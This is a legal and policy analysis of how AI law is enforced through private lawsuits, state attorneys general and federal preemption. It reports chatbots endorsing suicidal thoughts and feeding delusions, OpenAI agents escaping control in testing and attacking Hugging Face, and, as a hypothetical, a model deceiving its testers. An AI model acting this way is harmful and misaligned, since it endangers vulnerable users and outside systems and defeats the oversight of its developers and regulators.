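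Congress can't safely avoid the problem by handing AI oversight to the Fed. In a footnote in *Cook*, the Court said it was not suggesting that Congress could give the Fed regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy. The Fed might examine how banks use AI, but testing whether a new model can break into computers would be hard to present as central banking.

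## Private rights of action

Even a well-designed commission depends on officials who agree to bring cases. A private right of action lets private parties sue over a violation without waiting for the government.

A legislature usually has to grant a private right of action expressly. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), federal courts have rarely inferred one from a statute that doesn't mention it, and they have long held that consumers can't sue under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Most states have their own consumer protection laws that let consumers sue, however.

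### How it differs from other suits

Plaintiffs in ordinary negligence and product-liability suits rely on rules that judges developed, so they don't need to show that the company broke a statute. In April 2026, families of people killed or hurt in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven such suits against OpenAI. They say that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence and should have told the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). No legislature had to authorise these suits, but the families have to prove that OpenAI owed them a duty and that its failure caused the deaths and injuries.

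A plaintiff with a private right of action has to prove a breach of the statute and whatever injury the statute requires, which may be very little. One complaint can include both statutory and tort claims. When Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, she alleged negligence, a defective product, and a breach of Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025).

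Citizen suits are meant to secure compliance. Under the Clean Water Act, someone who uses a polluted river can ask a court to order a factory to obey its permit and pay penalties to the Treasury. The plaintiff can recover legal costs but not damages.

A whistleblower can sue under the False Claims Act on the government's behalf over fraud against it, and typically keeps 15 to 30 percent of any recovery. An engineer could sue, for example, if her employer lied about a model's safety tests to sell it to a federal agency. But these suits still depend partly on the government's appetite for enforcement, because the Justice Department can take over a case or ask a court to dismiss it, and in 2023 the Supreme Court confirmed that judges should nearly always grant a request for dismissal.

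### When a suit is worth filing

A plaintiff who cares only about money will sue if

p(A + F) > C

where p is the chance of winning, A is the award, F is the legal fees that the loser must pay if the plaintiff wins, and C is the cost of the case. American courts normally make each side pay its own lawyers, so F is zero unless a statute says otherwise.

Suppose a chatbot company exposes the private conversations of 50,000 users, who lose an average of $50 each. A lawsuit has a 40 percent chance of winning. Suing alone costs $20,000, while a class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue for everyone in the same position, costs $2 million. The statute makes a losing company pay all the plaintiffs' costs. The table compares awards for actual losses with fixed statutory damages of $1,000 per user, which users can claim without proving how much they lost.

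| Suit | Award if the plaintiffs win | Expected recovery, with fees | Cost | Worth filing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user, actual loss | $50 | $8,020 | $20,000 | No |
| One user, fixed damages | $1,000 | $8,400 | $20,000 | No |
| Class action, actual losses | $2.5 million | $1.8 million | $2 million | No |
| Class action, fixed damages | $50 million | $20.8 million | $2 million | Yes |

Fixed damages and a class action together make the suit worth filing even with a 4 percent chance of winning. Neither is enough alone, even if the company pays a successful plaintiff's fees. In practice, the class's lawyers usually pay the costs and take a share of the award. If they expected a quarter of the $50 million and nothing else, they would need a 16 percent chance of winning.

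A family suing over a death can win enough to justify the cost of the case without any special statute. For example, a case that costs $500,000 is worth bringing if it has a 20 percent chance of winning $5 million. This probably explains why private suits against AI companies have concentrated on deaths and serious injuries. People who suffer small losses have little reason to sue unless a legislature gives them one.

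### Private suits as insurance against a president

Legislators have long understood these incentives. Farhang (2011), in *Litigation and Reform*, counted more than 1.6 million lawsuits enforcing federal laws over the previous decade and found that private parties had filed about 97 percent of them. The lawsuits covered fields including civil rights, consumer protection, the environment, labour and securities.

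Farhang, in *The Litigation State*, argues that Congress deliberately encouraged private suits, partly so that its laws would be enforced even when presidents opposed them. From the late 1960s, Congress increasingly combined private rights of action with recoverable fees or multiplied damages. *Legislating for Litigation* attributes much of this increase to divided government and growing polarisation. Democratic Congresses facing Republican presidents used private suits as "enforcement insurance" in case the executive branch did not carry out the law. According to Farhang (2021), Congress also writes more detailed rules when it relies on courts, which leaves agencies less discretion.

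The incoming Democratic Congress will have the same motive, and it may find some Republican support. Burbank and Farhang (2021), in *A New (Republican) Litigation State?*, studied bills from 1989 to 2018 that contained private rights of action and made losing defendants pay plaintiffs' fees. Republican support for such bills rose in the last eight years of the period, though many of those bills presumably served causes Republicans already favoured.

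The 1.6 million figure doesn't show what happens when an agency cuts back enforcement, and it counts a small consumer claim the same as a government case against an entire industry. The recent AI suits are more direct evidence, though there are few of them. A California court had twelve cases against OpenAI in one coordinated proceeding in February 2026 and about two dozen by July. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. This growth came after the FTC set aside the Rytr order.

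That shows plaintiffs could keep filing without federal officials' agreement. It doesn't prove that private lawyers were filling a gap the FTC had left, because chatbot use was also growing and each new complaint gave other families a model to follow. A long federal retreat could still make plaintiffs' work harder, since private lawyers often build on evidence that government investigators found first.

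### Illinois's biometric privacy law

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) is the best test of what a strong private right of action does to technology companies. It requires companies to give notice and get consent before collecting fingerprints, voiceprints or scans of people's faces. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for fixed damages of $1,000 if the company was negligent or up to $5,000 if it acted intentionally, as Reed Smith's *The Clay Decision* explains. A successful plaintiff can also recover legal fees.

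Almost nobody used the law before 2015, but people have since filed well over a thousand suits under it. The state's supreme court encouraged them in 2019 by ruling that a plaintiff need not show harm beyond the violation. Facebook users sued in 2015 over software that recognised faces in their photographs. The company agreed to pay $650 million, and a judge gave the settlement final approval in 2021. The case lasted through parts of three presidencies, and no federal official's views on privacy could have ended it.

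Texas has a similar law, but only its attorney general can enforce it. The state first sued under the law in February 2022, almost seven years after the Illinois users sued. The defendant was again Facebook's owner, by then called Meta, which had already announced that it would shut the feature down. Texas settled for $1.4 billion, so a public enforcer can win more than private plaintiffs when it acts. But Texans had to wait all those years for one official to decide the case was worth bringing.

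BIPA suits have led companies to change their behaviour as well as pay money. In 2022 the facial recognition company Clearview AI settled a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups, agreeing to stop selling most private companies nationwide access to its database of faces.

The law's incentives then became too strong. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a new violation. A worker who scanned a finger twice a day, 250 days a year, would reach 2,000 scans in four years, worth $2 million in damages at the lower rate. White Castle, a restaurant chain, said its total exposure could exceed $17 billion, although the court noted that trial judges could award less. ArentFox Schiff's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively* recounts that the company and its supporters warned of "annihilative liability".

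Illinois amended the law in August 2024 so that repeated collection of the same identifier from the same person by the same method counts as one violation, according to Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds that BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*. The worker with 2,000 scans can now recover $1,000 for negligence instead of $2 million. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the limit to cases already pending when the amendment passed.

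The amendment was a reasonable correction, but it also shows that a legislature can weaken a private right of action. No official could have dropped thousands of workers' cases, yet the legislature reduced what those cases were worth after the workers had filed them. A legislature friendly to AI companies could do the same, and federal preemption could remove state claims entirely.

### The suits against Character.AI and OpenAI

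Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer III had formed an intense attachment to its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her main claims proceed. *In early ruling* reports that the judge treated the chatbot as a product, whereas Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says that whether it was a product remained an open question. The classification matters because a company can be liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, so the case left no final answer, and private plaintiffs have no duty to keep litigating for the sake of precedent.

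Character.AI entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026, citing legal and regulatory problems among others, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits, and people with unresolved claims then have to compete with other creditors for whatever money remains. The formula for filing a suit should therefore count only what a company will be able to pay.

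The cases against OpenAI are further from an answer. The twelve that the California court coordinated allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Coordination lowers the cost of each case by letting one judge handle the shared questions. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib and two from people who say ChatGPT induced psychosis. On 1 December the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026).

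OpenAI also faces lawsuits in both federal and state court. Courthouse News reported in *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* that a federal judge ruled that a similar case pending in state court was not reason enough to halt the federal suit. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted eight new complaints against the company by states and five by private plaintiffs.

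Most of these private cases rest on ordinary tort law. California passed a more specific law, SB 243, in October 2025. It covers companion chatbots, systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicidal content and must refer users at risk to crisis services. A person injured by a violation can sue for an order to stop it, for legal fees, and for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law took effect in January 2026, too late to cover the conversations behind the earliest suits.

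California's SB 243 is unusual in letting private parties sue. A parent, for example, can sue if a child was injured because a suicide protocol was missing. New York's companion-chatbot law and Texas's general AI law leave enforcement to their attorneys general, as the three state frontier laws do for their safety duties.

### What stops private suits

A plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury, even if Congress has said that anyone may sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the credit bureau TransUnion had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. It had sent reports with the false alert to other businesses for 1,853 members of the class, and the Supreme Court let those people seek damages. The alerts for the other 6,332 had stayed in the company's files. The Court held, five to four, that these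 members lacked standing for damages because a risk that never came about was not a concrete injury in itself.

The ruling doesn't bind state courts applying state law, and some let more plaintiffs sue. A state that wants private suits to work can therefore create a claim that people can bring in its own courts. A company may move such a case to federal court, but if the plaintiffs lack standing there, the federal judge must normally send it back.

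Arbitration clauses can prevent class actions in either system. Many companies' terms require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator one at a time, and the Supreme Court has generally enforced these terms under a 1925 federal statute. In the earlier example, such a clause would turn the $50 million class action back into 50,000 separate claims, few of which anyone would bring. States can't simply ban the clauses, but Congress can, as it did in 2022 for claims of sexual assault and harassment. People who never accepted the terms, such as the victims of a shooting, usually aren't bound by them. Companies also sometimes fail to enforce the clauses. In September 2026, a federal judge refused to send ChatGPT users' claims against Microsoft to arbitration but dismissed their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

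Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives online platforms another defence, because it prevents courts from treating them as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case* reports that OpenAI invoked Section 230 against the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide. The defence fits a chatbot less well than a social network, because the company's own system composes the answers. A developer can reply that the answers depend on users' prompts and on text that other people wrote.

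Causation may be the hardest obstacle. In Raine's case, OpenAI argued that his misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). It also pointed to other risk factors and to more than 100 occasions on which ChatGPT had directed him to help. In a case over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Fixed statutory damages reduce disputes over how much a plaintiff lost, but under a law like SB 243 the plaintiff must still connect the violation to an injury.

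### Suing before the harm

Suppose a frontier developer publishes a safety framework that promises to test every model for its ability to help build biological weapons, then skips the tests. Nobody has been injured, and outsiders probably don't know the tests were skipped. If a catastrophe followed years later, the victims could sue, but the developer might be unable to pay them, and damages that exceed a company's assets can't fully deter it. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a warning in Anthropic's share-sale filing that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

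Courts can sometimes act earlier. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) describes a case in which a woman said her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats against her, and a California judge ordered OpenAI in April 2026 to keep his account locked for several weeks. *TransUnion* also allows suits for an order to prevent future harm if the risk is imminent and substantial. But the woman could name the man, the danger to her and a simple step that would reduce it, whereas a person worried about a skipped biological test can't easily show that she is in more danger than anyone else.

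On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups nonetheless sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco, seeking to block the companies' development of AI models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026). The complaint quotes the companies' warnings about catastrophe and describes agents that broke into outside systems in 2026. Two months earlier, lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* had expressed doubt about suits to prevent an AI disaster.

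The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs seek court orders but not damages. Plaintiffs must have lost money or property, but in 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to fight an unlawful practice. A judge may hesitate to use this as grounds for stopping several of the world's largest companies from developing models.

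A narrower suit under the Unfair Competition Law might have a better chance. That law covers "unlawful" business practices, including breaches of some statutes that don't let private parties sue. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalty, but a group could ask a court to order a developer to run the tests its framework promised. The developer would argue that the legislature meant only the attorney general to enforce SB 53, and a court might agree. The group's case would be weaker still in New York and Illinois, whose frontier laws rule out private suits.

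### Whistleblowers

Someone inside the company would probably have to reveal that it had skipped the tests. Whistleblower protections let employees sue if an employer punishes them for reporting a problem. Employees can't use these protections to sue over the problem itself, but their reports can provide the evidence that an attorney general or a private plaintiff needs.

Whistleblower protections differ in which reports they cover. Bullock notes that the Great American AI Act would protect only employees who report a violation of federal law, whom California and other states already protect. An engineer who found that a model could deceive its testers might have no violation to report, because no law requires the company to stop training it. Senator Chuck Grassley's proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who tell the government about a "substantial and specific"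 danger, even if the company's conduct was legal. SB 53 already covers some warnings about catastrophic danger, but only those made by employees who work on the relevant safety risks.

Unlike the False Claims Act, none of these rules pays an employee for speaking up, and an employee with valuable company shares may lose far more than a salary. But the False Claims Act covers only fraud against the government. Defendants also argue that a private person who sues on the government's behalf exercises executive power without answering to the president, and a federal judge in Florida agreed in 2024. The Supreme Court's broad view of executive power in *Slaughter* may help their argument.

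### Too many suits

Private plaintiffs have no duty to choose cases that serve the public. In *Valuing the Deep State Part VIII*, Fukuyama blames private litigation for much of what Americans dislike about regulation, because people can use the courts to shift the rules. The earlier example supports part of this complaint. If a suit with a 4 percent chance of winning is worth filing, many innocent companies will have to defend themselves, and some will pay to avoid even a small risk of losing $50 million.

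Legislatures can reduce this problem while keeping private suits, most simply by capping total damages. The federal Truth in Lending Act, for example, limits statutory damages in a class action to $1 million or 1 percent of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. In the chatbot example, a $1 million cap would go too far, because the case costs $2 million and the expected recovery would be $1.2 million. With a $10 million cap, plaintiffs would need about a 17 percent chance of winning, which would eliminate the weakest suits but leave a reasonably strong one worth filing.

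A cure period gives a company time to fix a violation before anyone can sue. Texas's attorney general must allow 60 days under the state's AI law. A cure period makes sense for a missing page in a safety framework, but fixing a security flaw can't undo the theft of a model's weights. If developers could cure every violation, they could ignore the rules until somebody caught them, so a law should limit the cure to first violations that haven't hurt anyone.

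Agency screening lets officials see a claim before it reaches court. A worker who alleges discrimination under federal civil rights law must file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission before suing. The commission can investigate, settle the dispute or sue, but if it does nothing, the worker can generally demand permission to sue after 180 days. An agency with the power to veto suits would filter out more bad cases, but a reluctant official could also use it to block good ones.

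A state could give its attorney general 90 days to act before private plaintiffs can sue a frontier developer. In that time, the attorney general could take over a strong case or publish objections to a weak one. Plaintiffs could then seek a court order to comply, legal fees and a modest fixed sum.

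## State attorneys general

If a developer skips the safety tests it promised, a state attorney general may be able to sue before the model hurts anyone, because consumer-protection laws generally let the state sue over a misleading claim without proof of a loss. Private plaintiffs usually have to wait until someone is hurt. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, governors appoint five, and Maine's legislature and Tennessee's supreme court choose the other two.

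### What the office can do

An attorney general who suspects a violation can usually demand documents and testimony before suing, much as the FTC can, but a company can slow this process. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

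Most cases rest on state consumer-protection statutes, many of which borrow their wording from Section 5 of the FTC Act. These statutes are often stronger than Section 5 because they let a state seek penalties for a first violation. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation from OpenAI (PPC Land, 2026). California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, but if a judge counted each misled customer as a violation, 400 customers would bring the total to $1 million, the maximum for one violation of SB 53, the state's frontier AI law (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). A developer that misled more than 400 customers could therefore face a larger penalty under the older, general law than for a single violation of SB 53.

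Attorneys general can also enforce some federal statutes, including the children's online privacy law, and can sue for antitrust damages on behalf of residents. They can't enforce Section 5. Under the children's privacy law, no state may start a case against a company while the FTC has one pending against it over the same violation. A reluctant FTC could file a weak case and block new state cases until that case ended.

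Some attorneys general also supervise nonprofits, which gave California and Delaware unusual leverage over OpenAI when its nonprofit parent restructured the company in 2025. Before clearing the plan, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, obtained a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays Politico's reporting.

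### How a multistate case runs

A multistate case usually starts with a few offices that have noticed the same problem. They agree to share evidence confidentially, and one or two lead the investigation and send the demands for documents while the others lend lawyers or wait. The National Association of Attorneys General gives them a forum to coordinate. If the leaders find violations, they negotiate for the whole group and invite more states to join. The company often wants as many states as possible to sign, because each signature removes a potential lawsuit. Each state then files the agreed terms in its own court, where it can enforce them later without asking the others.

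A case against Google followed this path after the Associated Press reported in 2018 that the company kept recording people's movements after they had switched off a location setting. Oregon, with a Democratic attorney general, and Nebraska, with a Republican one, led the negotiations, and the investigation continued through a change of president. In November 2022 Google agreed to pay 40 states $391.5 million and explain its tracking more clearly. Texas sued alone and settled for $1.375 billion in 2025. Its settlement also covered other privacy claims, so the sums aren't directly comparable, but joining a coalition doesn't always get a state the most money.

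Joint investigations can also take too long. Several states began investigating Character.AI after Megan Garcia's lawsuit in 2024 and identified possible breaches of consumer-protection and privacy law. When the company went bankrupt, 40 attorneys general asked for safeguards in any sale of its business, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Character.AI had restricted minors' access to some features, but only voluntarily, so a buyer could lift the restrictions. A court-approved settlement a year earlier might have prevented that.

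### Do states fill federal gaps?

In *Federalism on Trial* (2015), the political scientist Paul Nolette traces how attorneys general have used coordinated lawsuits to make national policy since the 1980s. Their settlements with drug companies, for example, changed how those companies marketed medicines nationwide. The states sometimes worked alongside federal agencies and sometimes went further than those agencies wanted to.

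Nolette also counts multistate lawsuits against the federal government. States brought about 160 in Trump's first four years, roughly twice as many as in Obama's eight. Democrats led nearly all of the suits against Trump. Most of these suits challenged something federal officials had done, such as repealing a rule, so they are weak evidence that states take over enforcement when Washington retreats, though people often cite them for that. For example, a state can force EPA to restore a pollution limit without fining any polluter. After *United States v. Texas*, states can rarely sue over federal officials' failure to bring cases.

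Margaret Lemos and Ernest Young, in *State Public-Law Litigation in an Age of Polarization* (2018), distinguish suits in which a state defends its freedom to set its own policy from suits in which groups of states compete to control national policy. They expect the second kind to make polarisation worse, though they concede that many disputes mix the two. They also find that attorneys general are fairly polarised. If so, attorneys general will tend to lose interest in enforcement when a president of their own party does.

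This has been only partly true for AI. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that seven of the eight attorneys general who sued the company on 14 October were Republicans. The president was also a Republican, and his White House had pushed the FTC to ease off AI companies. Florida's Republican attorney general had sued in June. Because these Republicans weren't obstructing a president they opposed, their suits are better evidence that states can act independently than even many Democratic suits against Trump would be.

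States that are willing to bring cases may still impose light penalties. Atlas (2007), in *Enforcement Principles and Environmental Agencies*, compared 4,978 state penalties for hazardous-waste violations with 1,070 federal ones, imposed between 1986 and 1999. Both governments enforced broadly the same rules, since states can take over the federal programme only if their laws are at least as strict. The median penalty was below $10,000 in half of the 32 states, while the medians in EPA's regional offices ranged from about $13,700 to $54,200. State penalties were still typically much lower after Atlas allowed for the type, number and seriousness of the violations.

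Penalties also tended to vary with which party held the governorship and legislature or, in federal cases, the presidency and Congress. Unemployment and the economic importance of the industries that produced the most waste generally made no difference. That is mildly reassuring about California, whose economy depends heavily on technology companies, but a few famous AI developers may have more influence than a sector of metalworking firms.

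Environmental agencies, rather than attorneys general, set nearly all of the penalties in Atlas's study, mostly in private negotiations. An elected attorney general who wants publicity may be tougher than an agency official who has to deal with the same factory every year. Texas, for example, won billion-dollar settlements from Meta and Google. But its attorney general chose to publicize those cases, whereas almost nobody heard about the thousands that Atlas studied. Most breaches of an AI safety framework would probably be more like the cases in Atlas's study.

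A lenient state can also hinder a stricter enforcer. Atlas notes that federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether EPA may pursue a hazardous-waste violator after a state has begun its own case. A federal AI law that let states enforce it should settle this question in advance. Otherwise, a developer could use a lenient settlement with a friendly state to avoid stricter enforcement.

### Investigations and suits over AI

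Early state actions on chatbots were mostly letters and talks. In September 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's response to concerns about children (Insurance Journal, *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025). That December, 42 attorneys general told 13 companies to address chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions (PYMNTS, *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots*, 2025).

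In January 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sent a cease-and-desist letter to xAI, whose Grok chatbot had produced sexual images of people without their consent. By February his office was investigating the company and building its own AI oversight programme, according to The Criterion AI, a blog that relayed a Reuters interview.

In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its lawsuit has ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence and fraud, and names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Eight more states sued in October. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then gave users dangerous medical advice and helped some of them plan violence. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's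 impact on children* (2026). OpenAI says no system can be perfect and points to the parental controls and other protections it has built for teenagers.

Each of the eight states sued OpenAI in its own courts. A case that a state brings under its own law is hard to move to federal court, so OpenAI may have to defend itself before eight judges, and a win against Iowa wouldn't end the case in Kansas. The drawback is that eight offices pay for much of the same work. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the lawsuits came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. The settlement presumably made a similar case against OpenAI look worth the cost.

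California's November suit is different because it concerns what OpenAI did with models it hadn't released. In its complaint, the state says that hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. The state also accuses the company of ignoring its own policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. Those accusations sound like breaches of SB 53, but the complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a right the whole public shares.

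Public nuisance is a flexible but risky claim. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought the state had extended nuisance law too far. OpenAI also complains that California has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The complaint doesn't answer the allegations, but it would raise a fair question about Bonta's priorities if he ignored similar incidents at other laboratories.

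As of early December 2026, no attorney general appears to have sought a penalty under a state frontier AI law. The New York and Illinois laws aren't in force yet. In California, a watchdog group alleged in February that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta told Fortune (2026) that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. Ten months after the allegation, outsiders still can't tell whether the office found no violation, is still investigating, or never investigated.

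Bonta seems to have become much more willing to pursue a case against OpenAI between September 2025 and November 2026, most likely because of the July hack, though he held the same office throughout. The change was a reasonable response to new evidence, but a successor who preferred talks could reverse it.

### The September 2026 letter

On 24 September, 26 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) lists their demands:

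- federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts;
- government-led responses to incidents, with public findings;
- safety decisions by experienced people who are free from pressure to maximise profit;
- international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence;
- no displacement of state laws, and full authority for states to enforce the federal ones.

The correct count is 26 signatories (24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa), which matches the list from Illinois. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) counted only 23 states, for a total of 25. It seems to have left New York out of the total, since it lists 23 states "in addition to New York".

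Oklahoma's Gentner Drummond was the only Republican among the 24 state attorneys general in the coalition, which called itself bipartisan. A month earlier, 15 states with Republican attorneys general had written to OpenAI about the same hack. They told the company to preserve its records and stop the tests that led to the attack until it could show the tests were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In total, 38 states signed at least one of the two letters, and only Oklahoma signed both.

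| Date | Joint action | Attorneys general | Party |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Letter against a federal ban on state AI laws | 36 | Both |
| December 2025 | Letter to 13 companies about chatbots | 42 | Both |
| August 2026 | Letter to OpenAI about the hack | 15 | Republican |
| September 2026 | Letter asking Congress to regulate | 26 | Nearly all Democratic |
| October 2026 | Lawsuits against OpenAI | 8 | Seven Republicans, one Democrat |
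| October 2026 | Filing in the Character.AI bankruptcy | 40 | Both |

Republican and Democratic attorneys general seem to agree more about the danger than about what to do. Many from both parties joined efforts to defend their own powers and protect children, but almost no Republicans joined a request for broad federal regulation. Far fewer states joined the lawsuits than signed the letters, which takes little effort. More states may sue in the future, since 42 attorneys general sued Meta in 2023 after a long joint investigation.

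### Many offices, few specialists

Any of the 50 state attorneys general could sue a company that has misled people in every state. If each independently had a 5 percent chance of suing, the chance that at least one would sue would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. If half of them never sued because of their party, it would fall to about 72 percent, still far higher than the 5 percent chance with a single office. However, only one office can enforce the safety duties in SB 53.

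Donor ties are less dangerous when a company would have to win over many officials to avoid enforcement. In 2013 Donald Trump's charitable foundation gave $25,000 to a group supporting Florida's attorney general, Pam Bondi, days after a newspaper reported that her office was reviewing New York's allegations against his Trump University. Florida didn't sue. Bondi denied any connection, and a prosecutor later found no basis for charges. Whatever Florida's reason, New York and private plaintiffs pursued their cases and obtained a $25 million settlement in 2016.

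Different election dates give limited protection against a national swing, because thirty states elect their attorney general in midterm years such as 2026 and many offices can change at once. Elections can also affect when states bring cases. Six of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October were due to elect an attorney general three weeks later. The timing doesn't make the cases weak, but an official who needs votes has more reason to announce a suit over children and chatbots than to spend two years examining a developer's security records.

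Most state offices would also find those records hard to understand. An attorney general's lawyers handle everything from robocalls to criminal appeals, and few states can match even the small programme California is building. Offices often compensate by hiring private law firms, as Texas did in its facial-recognition case against Meta. Many of these firms work for a share of the money recovered. This lets a small state sue a huge company at little risk to its budget, but it draws lawyers to cases with large payouts and identifiable victims. A lawsuit brought only to make a developer run a biological test it had skipped would recover little or no money to share.

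Geography also limits which states can act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. Other states' courts can hear cases about products sold to their residents, but Iowa would struggle to sue over a model that a San Francisco company trained and used only in-house, unless the model did something in Iowa. Perhaps only one or two of the 50 states could act on risks that arise before release.

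### Which harms this route suits

State attorneys general are well placed to deal with harm that has already reached their residents and that a judge can understand without knowing how a model works. Examples include a chatbot that encourages a teenager to hurt himself, sexual images of real people, the careless sale of private conversations, and an advertisement for safety tests that nobody ran. The last example resembles a case that Texas settled in 2024 with Pieces Technologies, a company it said had exaggerated the accuracy of an AI tool for hospitals.

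State attorneys general are much less suited to deciding whether a model is safe to release. That decision requires engineers, sometimes classified information, and an answer within days or weeks. Bonta filed his complaint against OpenAI about four months after the hack, which is quick by legal standards, and he still says he lacks basic facts about most of the incidents. Suing afterward is also a poor remedy for stolen model weights or a pathogen that someone designed with a model's help.

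The signatories of the September letter seem to accept this. They told Congress that they were using existing state laws against frontier developers, but that "federal oversight is urgently needed to prevent future disasters". They also asked for authority to enforce federal rules. Federal specialists would then set the tests, and states could sue over violations if federal officials didn't. For that to work, the law would have to require that test results and incident reports go directly to the state offices, because a federal agency that didn't want a case brought could otherwise withhold the evidence.

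## Federal preemption of state AI law

State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can act without the federal government only while they have state law to sue under. Congress can preempt that law because the Constitution makes federal statutes supreme over state ones. A company that wants to avoid enforcement in all fifty states can therefore lobby Congress instead of each state legislature.

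### Floors, ceilings and conflicts

Preemption is express when Congress writes it into a statute, for example by forbidding states to regulate a named subject. If the statute is silent, a court may still find conflict preemption, either because a company can't obey both federal and state law or because the state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted.

Suppose a federal statute gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and a state gives them 24. A developer can obey both by reporting within 24 hours, so the state's deadline would probably survive if Congress had said nothing about state law. It would also survive if Congress had set a floor, a minimum that states may add to, as many do with the federal minimum wage. It would fall if Congress had set a ceiling, which states may not exceed.

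A federal ceiling can matter even if state law requires nothing beyond federal law. If both set a 72-hour deadline, the developer's duty would stay the same, but the state could lose its power to sue to enforce it.

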